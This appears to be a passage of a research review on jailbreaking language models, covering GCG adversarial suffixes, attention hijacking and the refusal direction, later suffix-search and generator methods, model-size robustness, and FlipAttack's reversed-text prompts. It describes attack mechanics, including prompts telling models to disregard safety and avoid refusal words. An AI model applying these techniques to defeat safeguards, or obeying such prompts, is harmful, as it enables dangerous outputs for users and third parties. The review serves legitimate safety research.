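How much of the attention output at the template tokens comes from the suffix? The attention weights give only a rough idea, because a token can receive a large weight and have a very short vector to offer. But the attention output is a sum, so it splits exactly into a part from the request, a part from the suffix and a part from everything else. The dominance score compares each part with the total. Expressed as a share, the score of a part *S* is

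$$D_S=\frac{y_S\cdot y}{\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

where $y_S$ is the contribution of that part and $y$ is the whole attention output. The dot in the numerator means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A part scores high if its contribution is long and points the same way as the total, and the shares of all the parts add up to 1.

Suppose vectors have only two entries and the prompt consists of a request and a suffix. The request contributes (1, 2) and the suffix (3, 0), so the total is (4, 2), with a squared length of 20. The suffix scores (3 × 4 + 0 × 2) / 20 = 0.6 and the request scores (1 × 4 + 2 × 2) / 20 = 0.4.

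Replacing the suffix with one that draws more attention leaves less for the request, because the weights still have to add up to 1. If the request's contribution halves to (0.5, 1) while the suffix contributes (6, 0), the total is (6.5, 1), with a squared length of 43.25. The suffix now scores 0.90 and the request 0.10, even though the request's wording hasn't changed.

In Gemma 2 2B, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other types of suffix, and the instruction's share shrank. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. Suffixes that worked on more instructions tended to have higher dominance scores.

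This last finding is a correlation, so a third property, such as how far the search had pushed down the loss, could raise both dominance and universality. But when the researchers damped hijacking, attack success fell by at least half, with little loss of usefulness on ordinary tasks. Attackers can also use the finding to make GCG suffixes more universal, up to fivefold in some cases. Changing the strength of hijacking therefore changes how well suffixes work, which makes a causal link to universality plausible. It doesn't establish that dominance accounts for most of the difference between a suffix that works on 2% of instructions and one that works on 60%.

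Other jailbreaks may have a similar effect on attention. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that attention to the unsafe part of a request falls across different models and jailbreak methods.

### The refusal direction

The dominance score measures how much a suffix contributes to the attention output, but not what effect that contribution has. In principle, a suffix could dominate the output and make refusal more likely. Explaining the jailbreak also requires knowing which part of the hidden state controls refusal.

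Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, had already found a candidate. A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average hidden state from the other:

$$r=\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

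They did this at every layer and every template token after the instruction, and kept the vector that best controlled refusal on separate examples. The direction of this vector is called the refusal direction.

Researchers found a refusal direction in the hidden states of each of 13 open chat models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the component along this direction from every hidden state, refusals dropped sharply and the models produced unsafe answers. When they added the direction's vector instead, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

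Arditi and colleagues then examined how one adversarial suffix affects this direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small model. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The hidden state at the last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction both for the instructions alone and with the random string. With the adversarial suffix, it looked much like the hidden state for a harmless instruction.

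Arditi and colleagues also identified the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend mainly to the instruction. When the suffix was added, it hijacked their attention, and they contributed much less to the refusal direction. The researchers stress that they studied a single suffix on a single model. They also only took measurements in this part of their work, so it shows what accompanies a successful attack but does not establish what causes it.

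Ball and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale with their 10,000 GCG suffixes per model. They measured how far each suffix moved the hidden state away from the refusal direction on each of the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 pairs per model. On all four models, larger shifts were associated with a higher chance of success. An increase of one standard deviation in the shift multiplied the odds of success by about 35 on Llama 2, 18 on Vicuna, 13 on Qwen 2.5 and 4 on Llama 3.2.

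A suffix also moves the hidden state in directions other than away from refusal. When Ball and colleagues analyzed these sideways shifts alone, they also predicted success. When the analysis included every factor, the sideways shifts were associated with more success on two models and less on the other two, while the push away from refusal kept its positive effect on all four.

Ball and colleagues describe most of their evidence as correlational, and their interventions had modest results. For example, when they reworded requests, versions closer to the refusal direction tended to be harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 for Qwen 2.5 and −0.18 for Llama 3.2.

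### One direction or several?

The title of Arditi and colleagues' paper oversimplifies slightly, as some of their own results show. With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, Llama-2 avoided giving harmful answers to most requests even without the refusal direction. The 7B version gave harmful answers to 22.6% of 159 HarmBench requests with that prompt and 79.9% with no system prompt. For the 70B version, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. After further tests, Arditi and colleagues concluded that the content of the system prompt did not fully explain the gap.

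Later work has found that more than one direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect on how often it refused. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026), Cakar, Guan and Kehe conclude from experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat that refusal is spread over many layers and token positions.

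All of this is compatible with the finding about suffixes, because a single direction can be a good measure of refusal even if refusal has several components, just as one thermometer can show that a house is cooling.

### Refusing and recognising harm

A suffix might make a model comply by hiding the harmfulness of the request, or the model might still detect the harm but fail to refuse. The refusal direction can't distinguish between these explanations, because it is computed by comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones, and Arditi and colleagues accept that it could represent "harm" or "danger". They found that a suffix suppressed the refusal direction, but they cite earlier work in which adversarial suffixes left a model's representation of harmfulness largely unchanged.

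The two results are compatible if the model represents harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the template tokens that follow. In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are far apart, so a prompt can affect one without the other. A jailbreak that asks the model to play a persona suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal in place, while one that disguises the request as computer code suppressed both.

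A third attack, which repeatedly rewrites the request, is harder to explain because it succeeded even though the refusal signal was active. It did suppress the harmfulness signal. So a jailbreak doesn't always need to suppress the refusal direction before the answer begins. Chua and colleagues left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it, and this result isn't evidence that GCG works like the rewriting attack.

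The harmfulness signal appeared in the models' hidden states while they wrote their harmful answers, even where it had been missing at the prompt. For the persona and rewriting attacks, it was about as strong as in other harmful answers, and a refusal signal returned with it, but too late to change the course of the answer.

GCG also appears to have something in common with jailbreaks that people can read. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) recorded how each of several jailbreaks changed the hidden states of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They averaged each jailbreak's changes into a vector and subtracted it while the model processed attacks that had previously worked. Subtracting the GCG vector, which they tried on three of the models, stopped every attack in the test, including role-play and requests split into pieces. Subtracting a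 random vector of the same length left 57% to 66% of them working. Most of the effective jailbreaks also lowered the harmfulness signal, but those that lowered it more were not clearly more successful.

### Why the first few tokens matter

The remaining account concerns the answer. As described at the start of the report, Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens. They explain the weakness by splitting the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ into two factors:

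$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\times p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. Training can bring the product close to zero by making the first factor tiny, even if the second stays close to 1. The model then looks safe in ordinary tests, but if anything gets it past the first token, it is likely to produce the rest.

GCG fits this account well because its loss depends only on how likely the model is to begin with a compliant opening. But if only the opening mattered, training that keeps later tokens safe should stop GCG about as well as it stops an attacker who supplies the opening directly. Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 answers that begin harmfully and then turn to refusal. The table compares attack success rates before and after this retraining, as percentages.

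| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmful tokens supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Forty harmful tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| GCG, on Qi and colleagues' 330 instructions | 36.5 | 18.4 |

The extra training almost eliminated the attacks that supply an opening. It also made GCG much less successful, but on the 330 instructions GCG still worked half as often as before. This may be because a suffix does more than produce an opening, as Ben-Tov and colleagues found when they started the answer with an affirmation and blocked attention. It could also be because a search can adapt to a retrained model, while a supplied opening stays the same.

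### Do the three accounts fit together?

These explanations are mostly compatible because they describe different stages of one process. The suffix takes up much of the attention at the template tokens, so less information from the request reaches them. The attention heads that normally produce the refusal signal then produce a weaker one, and the model becomes more likely to begin with a compliant opening. Safety training has less influence on later tokens, so after such an opening the model usually continues to comply.

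Much of the evidence for this chain comes from separate studies on different models. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026) connects the first two stages. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention from later tokens than other tokens do. Punctuation marks and template tokens are often sinks. Suffix tokens tend to become sinks too, and the study traces their effect to a gradual weakening of the refusal signal from layer to layer. Reducing the sinks' influence cut attack success by up to 84%. The results held for several models and several kinds of suffix attack.

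The accounts agree less about when the outcome is settled. Read strictly, the first-tokens account implies that the suffix is no longer needed once the model has written "Sure, here is". Ben-Tov and colleagues' blocking test contradicts this, since most attacks failed even with the affirmation in place. What happens at the template tokens evidently continues to affect the answer after those first words.

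*Any-Depth Alignment* gives a possible reason. The study inserted the template tokens that open the assistant's turn, where the signal of harm is clearest, into the middle of a harmful answer. The longer the answer had run, the clearer the signal at those tokens became. If a model's assessment of harm is easiest to detect at the template tokens, interference there could do more damage than a bad opening alone. This is an inference from two studies, neither of which tested it directly.

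Newer training may also block the last step of the attack without affecting the earlier ones. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, which suppresses unsafe tokens deep into the answer, made models more resistant to attackers who supply the opening of the answer. In such a model, a suffix could still draw attention away from the request but fail to get a complete harmful answer.

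Most detailed studies of suffixes used small models. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 1.8B have about two billion parameters each, Qi and colleagues retrained a model with seven billion, and Ball and colleagues' four models ranged from one to 13 billion. The refusal direction exists in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Chua and colleagues extended their analysis to models of 70 and 72 billion, but left out GCG. Cakar and colleagues found that larger models resisted suffix attacks within the study's computing budget. The mechanism may be weaker in larger models, or exploiting it may only require a longer search.

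## Suffix search from 2024 to 2026

GCG is more than three years old, and most of the models it first jailbroke are obsolete. Suffix search still works on many open models, including some released in 2025, and it has had some success on GPT-4o. But the original algorithm does much worse on several newer models than on Vicuna. Some of the highest success rates for its successors were measured with lenient judges or a hundred tries per request.

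Published success rates for GCG vary widely even on a single old model. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) list five AdvBench results for Llama-2-7B, ranging from the original 88% down to 23.7%. In their own tests on the newer Llama-3.1-8B and on Gemma-7B, suffixes built for single requests succeeded about as often as no suffix. Their version of the search stopped early if it stalled, which may have lowered its success rate. They also think developers have probably trained newer models to resist such a well-known attack.

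Someone who has a model's weights has little need for a suffix, because they can write the opening of the model's answer themselves. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also tested this method, trying three wordings per request and counting a success if any of them worked. It succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 99% to Qwen3-8B, but only 22% to Gemma-7B. It took about 7 hours on an A100 processor, compared with about 64 for GCG. Suffixes are therefore most useful against chatbots that let users write only their own messages, where they usually have to transfer from another model.

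Some successors to GCG change the objective, the search or where the added tokens go. Others train a generator that produces suffixes without a new search.

### Changing the objective

GCG targets a compliant opening, which is a less reliable sign that the model will comply than it used to be. None of the three models that Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tested naturally begins an answer with "Sure", even when the request is harmless. Gemma-7B often wrote something close to the target opening and then refused.

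An alternative is to aim at the refusal itself. Cakar and colleagues kept GCG's token swaps but replaced the target opening with the refusal direction described in the previous section. In their broadest version, the loss measures how strongly the hidden states point along that direction, averaged over all *L* layers and *P* token positions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{LP}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left(h_p^{(\ell)}\cdot\hat r\right)^2$$

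Here $h_p^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token $p$, and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Cakar and colleagues ran each search for 200 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat and scored the answers with three judges. The table shows success rates as percentages.

| Method | Refusal words | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG | 76 | 0 | 0 |
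| Refusal direction, one layer and token | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| Refusal direction, all layers and tokens | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Refusal direction removed inside the model | 98 | 54 | 62 |

The new objective scores clearly better than GCG in the refusal-word column, but the other columns show that almost none of the suffixes' "successes" were harmful answers. Removing the direction inside the model produced many harmful answers, so the model was capable of them, but 200 steps of suffix search had a far smaller effect.

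*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that adding a term to GCG's loss to target the model's refusal mechanism raised the success rate on Llama-3 from 2% to over 56%. The same suffixes worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4o.

### Changing the search

GCG usually uses all 500 steps on one path, which may lead to a dead end like "owl sun" in the worked example. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) split the 500 steps across several paths. They made ten runs of 30 steps, then continued the four most promising suffixes for 50 more steps each. They chose the four by their average loss and also by their loss on the hardest half of the requests, because the average can fall when a suffix improves on requests it already breaks, which doesn't help the attacker.

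On Llama-2-7B-Chat, success rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. When the researchers tried the suffixes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it rose from 44.8% to 56.7%. Using several short runs is sensible because GCG runs differ so much, but these figures are weak evidence. The prompts told the model how to begin its answer, which is itself a jailbreak, and the paper gives no success rate for that instruction without a suffix. The caption of one table describes its standard deviations as placeholders. Search time fell from 471 to 195 minutes although the number of steps stayed the same. The paper attributes this to the staged structure of the search, but that doesn't explain the drop.

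Cakar and colleagues made a more radical change to save time. Their Soft-GCG keeps a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each suffix position, and gives the model the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. These averages can change smoothly, so the program can use the gradient to adjust all 20 positions at once instead of testing hundreds of swaps at every step.

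The finished suffix still has to consist of real tokens, and similar methods failed at this step in the 2023 experiments. Soft-GCG gradually narrows the probabilities during the run until each position is close to a single token. It was roughly 33 times faster than GCG on the same hardware, taking about 2.5 minutes instead of 81. Cakar and colleagues also report a higher success rate than GCG's, but they judged success only by checking responses for refusal words, so the speedup is much better established than the higher success rate.

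AI agents that rewrote suffix-search algorithms raised success against an open safety classifier from 48% to 80%, according to *Claudini* (2026).

### Changing the position

Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SlotGCG*, tested whether the end of the request is the best place for the added tokens. For each of 50 requests, they inserted five tokens at every position in turn, from before the first word to after the last. After 100 steps of GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the end did not give the lowest loss for any of the requests.

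The end is only one position among many, so it could fail to rank first in all 50 requests by chance. If each request had 16 possible positions and all were equally good, the probability of this would be 4%. The result is good evidence that the end isn't special, but weaker evidence that it is a bad choice.

Running a search at every position would take a lot of compute, so SlotGCG first estimates which positions are promising. It puts a filler token in each one, runs the model once and measures how much attention each filler token receives from the template tokens after the user's message. It then divides the adversarial tokens among the positions that received the most attention and optimises them as usual. Jeong and colleagues report that this raised success by 14% on average across several models and GCG-type methods.

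*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) compared tokens placed before the request with tokens placed after it. It used 100 AdvBench requests and five models with about 7 billion parameters each, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The table shows percentage success rates on the model used for the search. "Either place" counts a success if the same tokens worked before or after the request.

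| Model | Built as prefix: used as prefix | Built as prefix: either place | Built as suffix: used as suffix | Built as suffix: either place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 | 60 | 61 | 45 | 46 |
| Mistral | 71 | 80 | 94 | 94 |
| Llama-2 | 35 | 36 | 40 | 41 |
| Vicuna | 83 | 99 | 91 | 97 |

Prefixes did better on Qwen2.5 and suffixes on Mistral, so neither position is better overall. The gain from trying both positions, which Eddoubi and colleagues emphasise, was at most one point in six of the ten comparisons. They didn't compare this with two tries in the same position, so some of the larger gains may come simply from trying twice.

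They then tried the tokens on the other models. Each cell in this table gives the success rate for tokens built as a prefix, then for tokens built as a suffix. A success in either position counts.

| Built on | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 15 / 12 | 1 / 0 | 37 / 39 | 1 / 0 | 60 / 61 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28 / 27 | 61 / 46 | 56 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 52 / 52 |
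| Mistral | 12 / 13 | 1 / 1 | 80 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 61 / 63 |
| Llama-2 | 20 / 25 | 1 / 5 | 43 / 59 | 36 / 41 | 61 / 73 |
| Vicuna | 14 / 12 | 1 / 1 | 31 / 44 | 0 / 0 | 99 / 97 |

The target model matters far more than the suffix's position. Suffixes built on other models almost never worked on Llama-2 or Qwen2.5, but they worked on Vicuna at least half the time. Moving a suffix to the front made a large difference on Vicuna, where suffixes built on Llama-2 worked on 24% of requests in their original position and 73% when success in either position counted. The study gives no success rates for requests without a suffix, and a model that answers many of those would also score high.

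The attention-hijacking account from the previous section may explain suffixes better than it explains adversarial tokens in general. In successful prefix attacks, the request still received more attention than the added tokens in most layers. The two results don't contradict each other, because Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the opening tokens of the answer, while Ben-Tov and colleagues studied the template tokens.

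### Replacing the search with a generator

A suffix generator shifts most of the computation to a single training stage. Basani and Zhang (2025), in *GASP*, trained one that writes human-readable suffixes and needs only black-box access to the target. Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *SALSA*, used 1,686 GCG suffixes from Ben-Tov and colleagues' published collection as training data. About three quarters came from Gemma 2 2B and the rest from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

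Their generator is a variational autoencoder, a network in which one half compresses a suffix into a list of numbers and the other half rebuilds the suffix from that list. Training also pushes these lists towards a standard random distribution, so the program can later produce a new suffix by drawing random numbers and feeding them to the rebuilding half, without knowing the request. Producing 100 suffixes took 0.041 seconds, compared with 367 seconds per request for GCG, though the 0.041 seconds excludes the time the target model needs to answer 100 prompts.

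Rajput and colleagues tried 100 suffixes on each request and counted a success if a safety classifier flagged at least one answer. The success rates were 96% on Llama-2-13B, 100% on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, 99% on GPT-3.5 and 45% on GPT-4o. None of the training suffixes came from these models.

A single generated suffix succeeded much less often, working on 5% of requests to Llama-2-13B. The table compares the measured success rates, in percent, with those expected if every try had an independent 5% chance.

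| Suffixes per request | Measured | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 48 | 54 |
| 25 | 73 | 72 |
| 50 | 84 | 92 |
| 100 | 96 | 99 |

Most of the 96% therefore comes from repetition. An attacker can easily repeat attempts, so the threat is real. But *SALSA* lacks a fair control, which would give plain requests 100 tries too, as Nguyen and colleagues did with Llama 2.

As a control on GPT-4o, Rajput and colleagues drew 100 suffixes at random from *SALSA*'s training collection. These suffixes succeeded on 32% of requests. The generator succeeded on 45%, but with 100 requests the two confidence intervals overlap. Another generator, trained only on suffixes from Llama-2-13B, reached 1%, and adding suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco raised this to 22%. Much of *SALSA*'s success on GPT-4o may therefore come from its varied collection of suffixes rather than from the network trained on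 it.

### Are larger models harder to break?

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on two small models and on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They used AdvBench and had GPT-4o write a set of requests for harmful computer code. The table shows success rates as percentages, averaged over ten runs.

| Requests and judge | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | GPT-OSS-20B |
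|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, refusal words | 93.3 | 68.7 | not used |
| AdvBench, GPT-4o | 62.6 | 39.9 | 4.0 |
| Coding, refusal words | 92.7 | 80.6 | not used |
| Coding, GPT-4o | 66.1 | 63.4 | 12.3 |

On the small models, checking for refusal words gave attack success rates 17 to 31 points higher than the GPT-4o judge did. The check was useless for GPT-OSS-20B, which rarely writes the listed phrases in its reasoning. The choice of judge can also create an apparent improvement. Tan and colleagues tried a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse suffix to escape dead ends. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the success rate measured by refusal words from 68.7% to 73.6%, but the rate measured by GPT-4o fell from 39.9% to 37.8%.

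Coding requests were more vulnerable on Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-OSS-20B, but on Qwen2.5-0.5B the difference was within the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble recognising harmful intent in a request for code. The small models may also refuse coding requests less often even without a suffix, but Tan and colleagues do not report their rates for plain requests.

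Success fell steeply with size, but the three models come from three developers and differ in much more than size. Cakar and colleagues made a better comparison by running Soft-GCG on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Success, measured by the absence of refusal words, was 100% at 270 million parameters, 57.7% at 1 billion, 33.6% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. This measure usually overstates success, so the zero is more convincing than the 100%, which came from a model that had become incoherent.

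*SALSA*'s suffixes, however, succeeded on every request to Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B, both larger than GPT-OSS-20B. Each request again had 100 tries, and there are no success rates for plain requests to these models either. The results therefore show that size doesn't guarantee protection, but they give little evidence of how much it helps.

Safety training can matter as much as size. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at several stages of its training. With ten steps of GCG, the success rate was 31% after the model had learned from example answers, 52% after preference training and 54% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B lowered the success rates of two other jailbreak methods but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%.

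### Real robustness or too short a search?

When a suffix search fails on a large model, the model may be robust, or the researchers may have stopped too soon. Larger models take more computing power to search, so a lab with a fixed budget tends to search them less thoroughly. Tan and colleagues tested about 20,000 candidate suffixes per run, compared with 256,000 in the original experiments. Cakar and colleagues point out that Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, which makes the search harder regardless of the model's safety training. They chose not to try longer suffixes and longer runs on larger models, partly because they lacked computing power and partly because of safety concerns.

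Longer suffixes can succeed much more often. *LARGO* (2025), which uses a different search method, reports that its success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 13% with 50-token suffixes to 65% with 300-token ones. A researcher who tried only 50-token suffixes might have concluded that the model was fairly robust.

Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, attacked LLaDA, which refines many tokens of an answer in parallel instead of writing from left to right. The suffixes mostly failed, but it is hard to tell whether the model or the limited search was responsible. A model that doesn't write the opening of its answer first may be a poor target for GCG. However, the search tested at most 1,920 candidates per request, less than 1% of the number used in the original GCG attack.

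There is also evidence that larger models need proportionally less computation to become robust to GCG. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes training models of different sizes on GCG attacks until the attacks succeeded no more than 10% of the time on a proxy task. The computation required grew more slowly than model size, as the number of parameters to the power 0.6. As a share of pretraining, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Training against a weaker attack didn't reach the 10% target at any size.

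Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the search on models of different sizes from one family, all with the same safety training, and increasing the budget tenfold each time. If success on the large models levels off at a low rate, they are robust to that attack, but if it keeps rising, they only take more compute to break. The final loss would also help distinguish the explanations. A high loss means the search failed to make the target opening likely, so a longer search might still succeed. If the loss is low and the model still refuses, as Gemma-7B sometimes did, the model resists even when the search achieves its objective. The judge should read whole answers, and plain requests should get as many tries as the attack.

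Ehghaghi and colleagues ran a small version of this test on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. GCG needed about 20, 174 and 400 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate. The largest model took 20 times as much computation to attack as the smallest. But each step on the largest model takes about 14 times as much computation, because it has about 14 times as many parameters, so the number of steps rose by less than half. In this range, most of the larger model's apparent protection comes from the extra computation needed to run it.

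However, the searches stopped after ten steps, which is too few to show whether success eventually levels off. The range of models was also limited. The largest open model targeted in these studies has 32 billion parameters, and the newest commercial targets, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are far behind the strongest models of late 2026.

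## FlipAttack: reversing the words or letters of a request

In FlipAttack, the attacker writes the request backwards, tells the model how to restore it and asks for an answer. The attack doesn't need gradients, an open model to practise on or a strange-looking suffix. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) tested it in *FlipAttack* on eight models from 2023 and 2024 and measured an average success rate of 78.97%. They first posted the technique in October 2024 and published it the next year at ICML, a machine learning conference. Their results are better supported than their explanation of why the attack works.

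Earlier attacks had also disguised requests. Besides Base64, Wei and colleagues had listed Morse code, Pig Latin and ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) held whole exchanges in cipher. Their prompt explained the cipher and gave three examples of unsafe answers written in it. On questions about crime, GPT-4 then answered unsafely 55.3% of the time in Morse code, 68.3% in ASCII (a number for each character) and 73.4% in a Caesar cipher that shifts each letter three places. Some earlier attacks had used reversal too. *CodeChameleon* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) reversed the word order of requests and put them inside a programming task, along with a Python function that showed how to undo the reversal. This worked on 70.7% of requests to the Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, 63.5%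 with 13 billion and 46.2% with 70 billion. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) includes a cipher that reverses the letters of each word. FlipAttack's main addition was a simpler method, and on one sample request its prompt took 311 tokens, compared with 1,252 for CodeChameleon.

### Four ways to reverse a sentence

FlipAttack has four modes. Here is each of them applied to "Give me a recipe for bread".

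| Mode | Text the model receives | Instruction for restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | bread for recipe a me Give | Reverse the order of the words |
| Letters within words | eviG em a epicer rof daerb | Reverse the letters of each word |
| Whole string | daerb rof epicer a em eviG | Reverse all the letters in the sentence |
| Mismatched instruction | daerb rof epicer a em eviG | Reverse the order of the words |

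Reversing the whole string has the same effect as reversing the word order and then the letters of each word. The last mode uses the same reversed text but tells the model to reverse only the word order. Following that instruction literally would produce "eviG em a epicer rof daerb", so the model must also reverse the letters of each word without being told to.

Liu and colleagues arrived at reversal while looking for a way to place noise to the left of every letter without adding new text. They used the rest of the request as the noise. In "bread", for example, moving everything after the "b" to its left gives "readb". Doing the same for the "r", with the "b" now fixed at the end, gives "eadrb", and the next two steps give "aderb" and "daerb", which is "bread" backwards.

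### The rest of the prompt

The attack fails if the model can't read the reversed request or only translates it back, so the prompt tells the model to restore the request silently and then carry it out. Liu and colleagues wrote four versions of these instructions. The basic one states the rule for restoring the text. The second also asks for a step-by-step solution, the third adds a structured role for the model to play, and the fourth adds examples of reversed text with its restored form.

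All four versions of the FlipAttack prompt include instructions to disregard safety and avoid words that often appear in refusals. Wei and colleagues found that forbidding such words can jailbreak a model even when the request is in plain English. Some of FlipAttack's success could therefore come from these instructions instead of the reversal.

The worked examples are a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues made them by cutting the request itself in half and showing each half both reversed and restored. For the bread request, the prompt would contain "Give me a" and "recipe for bread" in plain English. A model given this version can join the two halves without reversing anything, so this version is closer to an older trick of splitting a request into pieces than to a cipher.

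### The test on eight models

The main experiment used the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, with GPT-4 as the judge. Liu and colleagues report in an appendix that they varied the combination of mode and instructions by model. The table shows their choices and the success rates in percent. The last column gives the highest rate any of the 15 rival attacks reached on the same model.

| Model | Mode | Help beyond the basic prompt | FlipAttack | Best rival |
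|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Word order | None | 88.65 | 91.35 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Letters within words | Steps | 94.04 | 92.64 |
| GPT-4 | Whole string | Steps | 86.73 | 68.08 |
| GPT-4o | Whole string | Steps, role, examples | 90.77 | 92.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole string | Steps, role | 61.92 | 52.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mismatched instruction | Steps | 88.08 | 20.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Mismatched instruction | Steps | 27.50 | 3.27 |
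| Mixtral 8x22B | Whole string | Steps, role, examples | 94.04 | 87.69 |

FlipAttack worked on seven eighths of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while no other attack worked on more than about a fifth. On the GPT models and Mixtral, its lead over the best rival was often small, and it had no lead on GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o. Its average success rate was much higher than that of the runner-up, ReNeLLM (78.97% against 56.64%), partly because it did well on nearly every model, while each rival failed badly on some.

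The best single mode averaged 65.99% over the eight models, 13 points below the headline average, which tailored the mode to each model. Chance explains little of that gap, since a success rate measured on 520 requests is usually within two or three points of the true one. Liu and colleagues describe FlipAttack as a jailbreak that needs one query, which is true for each request once the attacker knows which mode suits the model, but finding that mode takes some test queries.

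The main results rely on instructions in the system prompt, which the user of a chat website usually can't write, though a programmer paying for direct access can. When Liu and colleagues moved everything into the user's message, the average success rate fell only slightly, to 75.84%. The rate fell from 88.08% to 80.19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and rose slightly on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. For an attack sent as a single user message, 75.84% is therefore the better figure.

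GCG averaged 7.40% on the same eight models, but this was with transferred suffixes. Liu and colleagues built the suffixes on Llama 2 7B, whose suffixes transfer poorly, and pasted them into the other models. On Llama 2 7B itself, they worked on 51.92% of requests, as scored by a list of refusal words. The 7.40% is a fair measure of what an attacker could do to a closed model with one small open model and about a day of computing, but it doesn't measure how well GCG works against a model whose weights the attacker has.

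### What the judge counted

Liu and colleagues checked several judges against the majority vote of three people on 300 answers. GPT-4 agreed with the vote on 90.3% of them. It labeled 10% of the harmless answers as harmful and missed 9.1% of the harmful ones. If it made errors at the same rates in the main experiment, the true average success rate would be about 85% rather than 79%, and the rate for Llama 3.1 about 22% rather than 27.5%. The ranking of the models would not change.

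The word list matched people's judgments in only 56% of cases. Its average for FlipAttack, 78.12%, is nearly the same as GPT-4's, but the figures for individual models show that this is a coincidence. The table lists these figures alongside each model's score on a test of reading reversed text. Liu and colleagues asked the models to restore 200 harmless reversed prompts and measured how closely the output matched the originals. All figures are percentages.

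| Model | Match after restoring | Success, GPT-4 judge | Success, word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.8 | 88.7 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 94.9 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4 | 92.0 | 86.7 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 90.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.0 | 61.9 | 83.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.5 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.8 | 27.5 | 84.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.9 | 94.0 | 62.9 |

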